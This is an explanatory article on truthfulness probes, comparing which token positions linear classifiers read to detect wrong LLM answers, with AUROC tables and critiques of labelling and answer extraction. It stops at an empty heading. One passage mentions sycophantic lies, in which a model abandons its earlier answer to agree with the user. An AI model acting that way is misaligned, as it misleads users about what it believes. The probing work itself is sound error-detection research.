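# Which tokens to read in truthfulness probes: exact answer tokens, the last token or an average over the response

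## What a truthfulness probe is and where it can read

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Training adjusts only the classifier, usually a logistic regression, and not the language model. Researchers use these probes to flag likely errors, which much of the literature calls hallucinations, and to study what a model computes about its own answers. A twenty-word response has at least twenty tokens whose activations the probe could read, and the probe's accuracy depends on which ones the researcher picks.

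### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector.

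The hidden state h(l,t) is the vector at token t after layer l. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the token's embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added by the end of layer l. Some work instead uses the output of a single block. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used the feed-forward block's output after preliminary tests showed no significant difference between the options.

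*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of mixed Hindi and English, stored 33 hidden states per token position for Llama-3.1-8B, one for the embedding and one for each of the 32 layers. A twenty-token response from that model therefore has 660 hidden states. In the Qwen2.5 models used in *Grounding Probes* (2026), each hidden state has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers, depending on model size.

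Models that generate text use causal attention, so the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. A hidden state in a response therefore depends only on the prompt and the response up to that point, as *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) notes. Adding words to the end of a response doesn't change earlier hidden states. Researchers also don't need to save the states during generation, because they can recover them all by passing the finished text through the model once.

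A later token's hidden state can draw on more text, but it does not necessarily hold more information about the answer. The hidden state is a vector of fixed length, and the model also uses it to predict the next token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) describes the earlier context within a single activation as compressed and filtered.

### The probe, its labels and its score

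The standard probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

h is one hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1, with a total of 0 becoming 0.5. Training chooses w and b so that p is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. Some papers reverse the convention. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), for example, uses a label of 1 for hallucinated answers.

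Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also compute w without logistic regression. They subtract the average hidden state of false statements from the average for true ones, which gives weights that point from "false" to "true" without any optimisation.

The labels come from questions with known answers. Orgad and colleagues ask a model a question such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it respond freely and compare the response with the reference answer, "Hartford". They label correct responses 1 and wrong ones 0, and exclude refusals. They usually count a response as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate almost everywhere. On one dataset, where the rule rejected some correct answers, they used a language model as the judge instead. Sarfati and colleagues also use a language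 model as judge, because plain string matching would mark "the FBI" wrong when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

Such a label applies to one model's response, so the same question can yield a 1 for one model and a 0 for another. It covers the whole response and doesn't identify which words are wrong. It is based on whether the response disagrees with a reference, not on whether the model intended to mislead.

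Most studies rate probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. If every correct answer is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the probe scores the correct answer higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

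AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are far too confident, and AUROC does not determine where to set the alarm threshold. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank true and false statements in the wrong order. For example, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction on affirmative sentences. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones.

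### The positions, marked on one example

Orgad and colleagues illustrate the positions with the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Suppose that the response ends with "in New England." and that the model splits "Hartford" into two tokens, "Hart" and "ford".

| Readout | Token in the example | Text that can influence the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-question token | the question mark | the question alone |
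| First exact answer token | "Hart" | the question and the response up to "Hart" |
| Last exact answer token | "ford" | the question and the response up to "Hartford" |
| Token after the answer | the comma | the same text plus the comma |
| Next-to-last generated token | "England" | everything except the final full stop |
| Last generated token | the full stop | the question and the whole response |
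| Mean over the response | every token from "The" to the full stop | a different stretch of text for each state in the average |

Exact answer tokens are the tokens that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct, regardless of the text that follows them. Changing "Hartford" to "New Haven" makes the response wrong, while changing "iconic" to "old" doesn't affect its correctness. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) similarly marks exact tokens in the question. For a question about the capital of South Carolina, the exact question tokens are "South Carolina" and "capital", and the exact answer token is "Columbia".

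Because attention is causal, the hidden state at the end-of-question token cannot depend on the answer that follows. If a model answers the same question with "Hartford" once and "New Haven" once, that hidden state is identical both times, so a probe there must give both answers the same score. The probe can estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, but it cannot judge a particular answer. In chat models, this position is a small group of tokens because the chat format inserts markers between the user's last word and the response. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained a separate probe at each of those positions and at each layer, then selected one.

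Names for these positions vary between papers. Mrykhin and Malykh call a readout before generation "to-be-generated" and one at the next-to-last token "second-last-token". If a model ends its response with a special end marker and the researcher counts it as a token, the marker is the last generated token and the full stop before it is the next-to-last.

Probes can also read a response in several less common ways. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the last token of the first generated sentence, on the reasoning that models often state the answer early. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) lists the first token of the response, sliding windows, and a rule that flags the response as soon as the classifier flags any token. Max pooling keeps each feature's highest value across all tokens.

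A probe can also read the end-of-statement token, which is the last token of a ready-made sentence that the researcher gives to the model, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." from the data of Marks and Tegmark. The label here depends on geography, not on the model's output. Marks and Tegmark read the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the main variation in the hidden states sometimes reflected the word itself, with sentences ending in "China" forming a cluster whether they were true or false.

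Vicidomini measured this problem with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Without a full stop, the last token is the word that differs, and the AUROC on the embeddings alone, before the first layer, averaged 0.534 across six models. With a full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences, and the AUROC on the embeddings is exactly 0.500. Any difference between the two sentences at the full stop must therefore have come from earlier tokens through the layers.

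### Averaging the states or averaging the scores

Papers describe averaging over tokens in two ways. *Grounding Probes* averages the hidden states of the response tokens and passes the result to a logistic regression. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token, which also gives a heat map over the text, and then averages the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) includes both descriptions. Its table describes the probe as using the mean activation, but the formula next to it averages token scores.

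For one fixed linear probe there is no conflict. Over T tokens,

(1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b) = w·((1/T) Σ h_t) + b,

because multiplying by w and adding can happen in either order. Take hidden states with only two numbers, a response of three tokens with states (2,1), (1,2) and (3,0), and a probe with w = (1,−1) and b = 0. The token scores are 1, −1 and 3, and their average is 1. The average state is (2,1), and its score is also 1.

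The equality holds only if the sigmoid is applied after averaging, as in McKenzie and colleagues and in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Applying the sigmoid to each token's score first gives 0.73, 0.27 and 0.95, which average 0.65, whereas the sigmoid of the average score is 0.73. This difference can change how responses are ranked, and therefore the AUROC. For example, a second response whose three tokens all score 0.8 ranks below the first on average score (0.8 against 1) but above it on average probability (0.69 against 0.65).

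The equality does not carry over to other kinds of probe. Kramár and colleagues also test probes that run each token's state through a small neural network before averaging, and for these the order of the two steps matters. The order also matters when taking a maximum instead of an average. In the three-token example, the highest token score is 3, but taking the highest value of each feature gives the vector (3,2), which scores 1.

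Everything so far concerns a probe whose weights are already set. Training is another matter, and Sadeghi and Becker keep the two steps apart: estimating the direction w from training texts, and then scoring new texts with it. The training step has a different outcome when its inputs are averages. Their formula for the direction that best separates two classes is

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average state of correct and of wrong examples, and Σ_W, the within-class covariance, measures how widely examples of the same class scatter. With two uncorrelated features, each weight is simply the gap between the classes divided by the variance within them.

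Now suppose both features have a gap of 1 and a variance of 1 at any single token. The first varies independently from token to token, while the second varies between responses but stays constant within each one. A probe trained on single tokens weights the two equally. Averaging over ten tokens cuts the variance of the first feature to 0.1 and leaves the second at 1, so a probe trained on averages gives the first feature ten times the weight of the second. Logistic regression would produce the same two directions, given enough data and normally distributed classes with equal covariance. In real responses, the class averages also differ between positions, which makes the two probes' directions differ more.

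A comparison between "the mean" and "the last token" may therefore change the training, the scoring or both. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a new direction from the averaged states when they tested mean pooling, but when they tested the highest token score, they applied the direction from the last token to every token. They note that a poor result in the second test could mean that this direction does not suit the other tokens.

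### Where earlier work looked

Before 2025, most work read the final token of the answer or the final token of the prompt, the two approaches that Orgad and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier probes. The model either generated the answer or received it ready-made. Many of these studies also forced very short answers, sometimes a single token, so the choice of position could make little difference. One exception, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes on individual response tokens in 2023. The last generated token remains a common default, and *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* gives the usual reason, which is that this token can attend to everything before it. Orgad and colleagues let their models answer at length, used a language model to help locate the answer inside the response, and found the strongest signal at the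 exact answer tokens in most of their tests.

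## The direct comparison of token positions on ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran the main direct comparison of these positions, using the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In all four models, a probe at the last exact answer token beat one at the last generated token by 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC on average across the ten datasets. The gain varied a great deal between datasets and was slightly negative in two of the forty pairings of model and dataset.

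### The questions, the responses and the probes

Three of the ten datasets test whether the model can recall facts. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that need more than one fact. Orgad and colleagues built the third, Movies, which contains questions about who played a given character in a given film. Two more, HotpotQA with context and Natural Questions with context, include passages to answer from. In Winogrande and Winobias, the model must decide which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Each Winobias sentence pairs a stereotypically male profession with a stereotypically female one, and the right answer sometimes goes against the stereotype. The task in NLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Math contains short arithmetic word problems, and the task in IMDB is to decide whether a film review is positive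 or negative.

Most datasets provided 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. Winobias had about 1,500 of each, and Math had about 2,000 and 650.

The models answered freely. Only IMDB needed a worked example in the prompt, because without one the models did not keep to the permitted labels, and it was unclear even on manual inspection whether some responses were correct. In the main experiment, the models used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token, so each question has exactly one response per model.

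Orgad and colleagues trained a logistic regression for every layer at each token position, then compared the positions using the layer that did best for each on validation data. Three positions are the same for every response: the end-of-question token, the next-to-last generated token and the last generated token. The other four depend on where string matching or a language model located the answer: the token just before it, its first token, its last token and the token just after it.

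They repeated the procedure with several random seeds, redrawing the split between training and validation data and resampling the test set. The spread is usually 0.01 or less but reaches about 0.03 on the small Math dataset. Differences of 0.01 between two positions on one dataset are therefore too small to mean much, but many of the gains at the answer tokens are ten times as large.

### How the signal changes along a response

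For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues measured probe AUROC at every layer for tokens from the end of the question to the end of the response. Middle and later layers usually gave the best probes. AUROC was high immediately after the question, before the model had produced a word, and fell as the response proceeded. It peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end of the response, though not to the same level. The other models and nearly all the datasets showed the same pattern.

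Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as information about the model's general ability to answer the question. The hidden state at the end-of-question token cannot reflect the particular answer, but this does not matter here because each question has only one response. With greedy decoding, the prompt determines that response, so the prompt's hidden states together determine whether the answer will be right. A lower AUROC at the end-of-question token means only that a linear probe predicts correctness less well from that single hidden state.

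The answer's last token gave better results than its first token or the token before it. This fits the "Hartford" example, where several names are still possible after "Hart". The token just after the answer performed about as well as the answer's last token, averaging 0.862 compared with 0.870 over the ten datasets for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 0.823 compared with 0.838 for the base version of Llama-3-8B.

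Moving one token too far can still lower the AUROC noticeably on some datasets. On base Mistral-7B, the AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.85 on IMDB and from 0.84 to 0.75 on NLI. On base Llama-3-8B, it drops from 0.65 to 0.57 on Winogrande.

Orgad and colleagues report results for each dataset but no averages. Giving the ten datasets equal weight produces these means:

| Position | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
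|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-question token | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.744 |
| Next-to-last generated token | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.739 | 0.773 |
| Last generated token | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.742 | 0.777 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.830 | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Gain of exact answer over last generated | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.081 |

The gain is similar in all four models, although they come from two developers and include both base and instruct versions. Probes on the last generated token do surprisingly poorly. On Mistral-7B-Instruct they do slightly worse than probes on the end-of-question token, which are ahead on five of the ten datasets, including TriviaQA (0.76 against 0.71) and HotpotQA (0.80 against 0.72). In the other three models the last generated token leads by 0.015 to 0.037, a small improvement given that the model has processed the whole response by then.

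### The gain on each dataset

Each cell below gives the AUROC at the last generated token, then at the last exact answer token. The figures come from the appendix of the same paper.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
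| Movies | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with context | 0.67 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.76 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Winobias | 0.65 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Winogrande | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.78 |
| NLI | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.78 / 0.91 |
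| Math | 0.82 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.95 |
| IMDB | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.96 |

On TriviaQA, reading the exact answer tokens raises the probe's AUC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85, so the share of pairs in which a wrong answer outranks a correct one falls from 29% to 15%. On Math, the same model improves from 0.74 to 0.92. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gain on Math is within a few hundredths of that, but on TriviaQA it improves only from 0.81 to 0.83. The TriviaQA result for Mistral-7B-Instruct alone would therefore overstate how much the answer tokens help detect factual errors.

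Averaged over the four models, the gain is 0.05 on the three datasets that test memory for facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and 0.11 on the other seven. On the memory datasets, the instruct models gain 0.085 on average. The base models gain less than 0.02, so the choice between the two tokens barely mattered for them. The largest gains are on Winobias, where the base Llama model's score rises from 0.59, not far above guessing, to 0.91.

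The last generated token beats the exact answer token in two cases, both on Movies, by 0.01 on base Mistral-7B and 0.02 on base Llama-3-8B. In both cases, reading one token later, just after the answer, matches or slightly beats reading the last generated token.

NLI on base Mistral-7B is a different kind of exception, because the end-of-question token scores higher (0.88) than the last exact answer token (0.84). In the other 39 pairings of model and dataset, the last exact answer token scores higher, sometimes by only 0.01. A possible reason for the exception, which Orgad and colleagues did not test, is that the model tends to give the same one of the three labels whatever the sentences are. Its answers would then be right mainly when that label was correct, and a probe could learn to recognise those cases from the question.

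The next-to-last generated token is an easy alternative to the exact answer token on one model, base Mistral-7B. Moving back one token from the end raises that model's ten-dataset mean from 0.745 to 0.792, which closes more than half of the gap to the exact answer token. Nearly all of the improvement comes from Winobias (0.65 to 0.84), Winogrande (0.51 to 0.66) and IMDB (0.85 to 0.95). On datasets like these, part of the answer tokens' apparent advantage comes from a problem with the final token, possibly because it is only punctuation or an end marker. The same step closes about a seventh of the gap on Mistral-7B-Instruct and none of it on the two Llama models.

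*Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a later study of twelve models, also uses the last token of the response, the token before the exact answer and the last exact answer token, and reports consistent trends across all three. Those trends concern how models encode truthfulness and don't establish that the answer token gives the highest AUROC, so they add little support for Orgad and colleagues' ranking.

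### The averages are averages of output scores

Orgad and colleagues tested no probe on averaged hidden states. They mention taking a mean as a common alternative to reading the last token, and their tables have several rows with "mean" in the name, which makes this easy to miss. Those rows involve no probe. They average either the model's probabilities for the tokens it generated or its logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probabilities. For a response of N tokens, the probability version is

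(1/N) Σ P(y_i | Q, y_1, ..., y_(i−1)),

where Q is the question and y_i is the i-th generated token. A high average means that the model gave high probability to its own words. They also tried the lowest and highest value in place of the average, and calculated each score once over the whole response and once over the exact answer tokens only.

Restricting output scores to the answer often helps. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaging probabilities over the whole response gives a mean AUROC of 0.596 across the ten datasets, and averaging over the answer alone gives 0.663. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of the lowest logit rises from 0.63 to 0.75. The words around an answer evidently make the output scores less informative. They could plausibly do the same to an average of hidden states, but a probe on averaged states is trained, so it can learn to favour features that survive the averaging, which a plain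 average of probabilities cannot do.

On TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens does about as well as the probe at the last of those tokens. This baseline scores 0.85 against the probe's 0.84 with base Mistral-7B, and both score 0.82 with base Llama-3-8B. Hidden states are therefore unnecessary for trivia questions to a base model if the location of the answer is already known. Over all ten datasets, however, the baseline averages only 0.698 on base Mistral-7B, against 0.830 for the probe, and it is close to guessing on Winogrande and NLI.

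The "majority" row in the main results table is for a detector that always predicts the most common label. Such a detector gives every response the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5, but the row contains values such as 0.63 and 0.77. These match the share of greedy answers that each model got right, so they are accuracies and readers should not compare them with the other rows.

### Choosing among thirty answers

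The results so far come from ranking responses to different questions. A probe can do well at this partly by recognising hard questions, without judging the particular answer. Orgad and colleagues also ran an experiment where recognising hard questions doesn't help. They sampled 30 responses to each question at temperature 1, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities. They then scored all 30 with a probe at the last exact answer token and kept the response with the highest score.

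The table gives the percentage of questions with a correct final answer under greedy decoding, under a majority vote among the 30 samples and under selection by the probe.

| Model | TriviaQA | Math | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 / 65 / 62 | 25 / 49 / 60 | 69 / 62 / 83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63 / 67 / 71 | 55 / 57 / 70 | 77 / 77 / 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66 / 68 / 68 | 30 / 62 / 70 | 73 / 66 / 84 |
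| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69 / 71 / 73 | 89 / 91 / 91 | 75 / 76 / 83 |

The probe usually improves on greedy decoding, often by a wide margin on Math and Winobias. A majority vote is a harder baseline to beat, since it needs no training and uses the same 30 samples. On TriviaQA, the probe beats the vote by 2 to 4 points in the instruct models, matches it in base Llama-3-8B and falls 3 points below it in base Mistral-7B.

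The totals combine large gains and large losses from using the probe instead of a majority vote. When Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, 29 samples named Caerleon and one named Blaenavon, which is correct. The probe chose Blaenavon. On TriviaQA questions where the model repeated one wrong answer in at least half of its samples but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose a correct answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. A majority vote cannot succeed on these questions. Where most samples were correct but a few were not, the vote was right 99% of the time and the probe 89%.

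Orgad and colleagues offer this selection as a diagnostic and not as a way to fix errors. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer while consistently generating a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned that idea into a measurement. For a question q, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate answer and calculate

K_q = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

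K resembles AUROC, except that all the pairs belong to one question, so a detector can't raise its score just by recognising hard questions. One example question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect candidate answers make eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B's probability of generating each answer orders three of the eight pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. A linear probe on the model's hidden states orders all eight correctly.

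Across three models and four types of factual question, K was higher for the probe than for any score calculated from output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The practical benefit was smaller, since using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. A majority vote reached 22.0%. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, so no selection rule could have helped with those. The experiment supports the idea that hidden states can distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question, but it does not compare token positions, because the answers were short, usually just a name.

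*Inside-Out* compares the probe with output probabilities, as do Orgad and colleagues, but neither reports a classifier that reads only the words of the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports one for answers that a model generates itself. Using ten features of the visible answer text, it matched or beat probes on the hidden states. The same paper found that rule-based correctness labels can create a probe signal that doesn't reflect truth but persists when researchers test the probe on other data. Orgad and colleagues relied mostly on such labels.

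The audit did find hidden information in a task where the candidate answer gives no clue to whether it is right. An ant moves around a grid, and the model is given a candidate for its final square. A control that used only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, against 0.59 for the margin in the model's own output. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the audit found essentially no hidden information.

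This criticism matters much more for the claim that models know more than they show than for error detection. A probe that flags wrong answers is useful even if it relies on their wording. But the hidden state at the last answer token encodes which answer the model gave, and a text-only control for each dataset would show how much of the gain at that token comes from the words themselves.

### Poor transfer between tasks

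The gains at the answer tokens also depend on training the probe on the task it is tested on. For each dataset, Orgad and colleagues picked the best token and layer, trained probes there on the other datasets, and tested them on the chosen dataset. Most scores were above 0.5, which looks like evidence of a general truthfulness signal.

The transfer results are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because of the scoring. Orgad and colleagues took the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a reversed ranking also counted as a success. Scores therefore can't fall below 0.5, and even a probe with no signal will usually score slightly above it. The transferred probes rarely beat the strongest logit baseline, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, with TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies in one group and Winobias, Winogrande and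 NLI in another. Probes also transferred somewhat from TriviaQA to Math but not in the other direction, which Orgad and colleagues could not explain.

Reading a different token doesn't remove the problem of poor transfer between tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes at the stop token that ends a response and at the token before it. They used seven datasets and three newer models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes transferred well between three sets of factual questions but poorly between those and biology or mathematics. The researchers also compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes transferred better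 between tasks when their weights were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes can transfer poorly even when a shared signal exists. A probe trained on one kind of example may combine a general direction with features specific to that kind, which make it fail on others. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with probes that read an average over the tokens. Probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement, such as definitions, facts about fiction and logical inferences, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. One probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each of them, so at least one direction works across all the domains, even though training on a single domain fails to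 find it.

Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their tasks, and it performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes. The two results agree better than the titles suggest, because both successful mixtures included examples from the domain under test. When Azizian and colleagues left out the target task, performance dropped substantially on every task. A developer who wants the advantage of the exact answer tokens on a new kind of question will therefore probably need to collect labelled answers to questions of that kind.

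## How the answer tokens are found, and whether the comparison is fair

A program can find the last generated token by going straight to the end of the response, but to find the exact answer tokens it must first work out which words are the answer. Orgad and colleagues do this with string matching and a language model, and use their definition of exact answer tokens only to check the results by hand.

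### The extraction procedure

When the possible answers form a small fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative", Orgad and colleagues find the answer with simple rules. For open questions, they search the response for the reference answer and, if they find it, use that string as the answer span. Otherwise they show Mistral-7B-Instruct a few worked examples and ask it to copy out the short answer, or to output "NO ANSWER" if the response doesn't address the question. A program checks that the copied text occurs in the response. If five attempts give no valid answer, they drop the question from the dataset.

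They searched for the reference answer first so that the language model had to process only the remaining responses. They dropped responses with no identifiable answer because these are mostly wrong. If the probe had read some substitute token in them, it could have learned to recognise that token as a sign of a wrong answer.

They also had each model extract the answers from its own responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The success rate was 99% for both base models, 96% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 95% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These models can usually find their own answers, but this doesn't test the spans used in the main experiment, where a string search located most of the correct answers.

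### Right and wrong answers get their spans differently

For open questions, the string search that labels a response as correct also marks its answer span, while Mistral-7B-Instruct marks the span in wrong answers. This division is less exact on Natural Questions with context, where a language model assigned the labels. If the two methods mark spans differently, which token counts as the last answer token depends on the label, and a probe could learn that difference instead of truthfulness.

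Orgad and colleagues list examples of extracted answers that show how this could happen. The correct answer to one arithmetic question about the age of a skyscraper is 95, so the span ends on a digit. The wrong answers include "203 years after it was built" and "3 years before the 200th anniversary", which end on words. A probe that only distinguished words from digits would flag both as errors, but it would miss most of the other wrong answers in the list because they are plain numbers.

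On NLI with base Mistral-7B, averaging the model's probabilities over the answer tokens gives an AUROC of 0.02, so wrong answers nearly always have the higher average. Averaging the logits gives 0.93. The lowest and highest values in the span are near chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 or 0.49. An average also depends on how many tokens it covers, so correct and wrong spans may have had different lengths. Some label words are longer than others, but if that fully explained the result, a probe at the last answer token should also score close to 1, because it could read the word. It reached only 0.84. Orgad and colleagues don't discuss this odd result, and nothing similar appears in the other three models.

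Differences in extraction probably explain little of the overall gain. Winobias, Winogrande, NLI and IMDB have small sets of permitted answers, so the same extraction rules should apply to right and wrong answers. The average gain on those four datasets is 0.11, compared with 0.08 on the other six.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, a later study, also provides a check because it treated all answers alike. It used GPT-4o to extract every answer, with instructions to do so whether or not the response was correct. One of its worked examples is a wrong answer that names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone. The study allowed up to five extraction attempts and dropped the failures. When checked by hand, 96.62% of the answer spans were accurate.

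The two studies share two datasets and two base models. The table gives the AUROC of a probe at the last exact answer token.

| Dataset and model | Orgad and colleagues | *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Uniform extraction gives lower scores on TriviaQA and higher ones on HotpotQA, and the overall averages differ by about 0.01. The later study trained on 2,000 examples per dataset instead of 10,000, which could explain some of the drop on TriviaQA. Scores at the answer token therefore don't seem to depend much on the extraction method. The later study doesn't report matching scores for the last generated token, so its results can't confirm how much is gained by reading the answer token instead.

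### What dropping the failures does to the sample

On open questions, nearly all the dropped responses must be wrong, because a response that contains the reference answer always has a span. Orgad and colleagues don't say how many they dropped. The 5% failure rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answers 69% of TriviaQA questions correctly, gives a rough upper estimate. Out of 1,000 responses, 310 would be wrong, and 50 failures would remove about one in six of those.

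Every probe position uses the same reduced sample, so the remaining responses don't favour one position over another. But the missing responses often never give a clear answer, which means a probe at the last generated token can score them but a probe at the answer token can't. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases where the last token has an obvious advantage. A working detector would need a rule for these cases, such as using a second probe at the last token or flagging the response automatically.

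### The method does not need the reference answer

A language model can find the exact answer token without being given the correct answer, so *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* is wrong to dismiss the token as impractical on the grounds that a detector wouldn't have that answer. The reference answer is needed to label the training data, but that is true for a probe at any position. Orgad and colleagues used it to locate the answer only as a shortcut, and they note that a language model could extract every answer, correct or not. The GPT-4o extraction worked this way, with a prompt that contained only the question and the response.

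Some tasks don't need an extraction model because the format of the answer makes the right token easy to find. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) reused the Movies questions, added a set of mathematics problems, and read the final token of the actor's name or of the number.

The shortcut could still cause errors if a developer deployed a probe trained on the original spans. In use, the extractor would supply every span, including those of correct answers. A probe that had learned to associate the extractor's style of span with errors would then mark correct answers as wrong. Extracting all the training answers in the same way avoids this.

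### Reading which answer the model gave

A probe can also score well by recognising which answer the model gave. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the right answer is "no" for 800 of them. The model gets all 200 "yes" questions right, but it also says "yes" to 200 of the "no" questions.

| Model's answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "no" | 600 | 0 |
| "yes" | 200 | 200 |

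Suppose a probe detects only the word and scores every "no" above every "yes". There are 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong response. The probe orders 120,000 of them correctly, and the other 40,000 are ties between two "yes" responses, which count as half. The AUROC is 140,000/160,000, or 0.875, although the probe has no information about any particular question. If the right answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no" and the model made the same 200 errors, the AUROC would still be 0.69.

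This matters for the comparison of positions because the answer is easiest to read at the answer token, where the model computes the hidden state from the word's own embedding. By the end of a long response, the word may be harder to recover. A probe at the answer token could then outperform one at the last token even if the answer token's hidden state contains no more information about truth.

IMDB permits only two answers and NLI three, so of the ten datasets they carry the greatest risk that a probe learns which answer the model gave instead of whether it is correct. On Winobias the nouns change from sentence to sentence, but a probe could learn whether the chosen profession fits the stereotype for the pronoun. This could help it predict correctness, because a model that favours stereotypes is more likely to be right when its answer goes against one. The risk is smaller for trivia, where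 answers rarely repeat, but there the spans of right and wrong answers are found differently. None of the ten datasets is clearly free of both problems.

The experiment in which a probe chose among 30 sampled answers to the same question is only a partial control. A probe that always chose "no" would still be right on 80% of the questions in the example, as long as "no" was among the samples.

### Controls that would expose the problem

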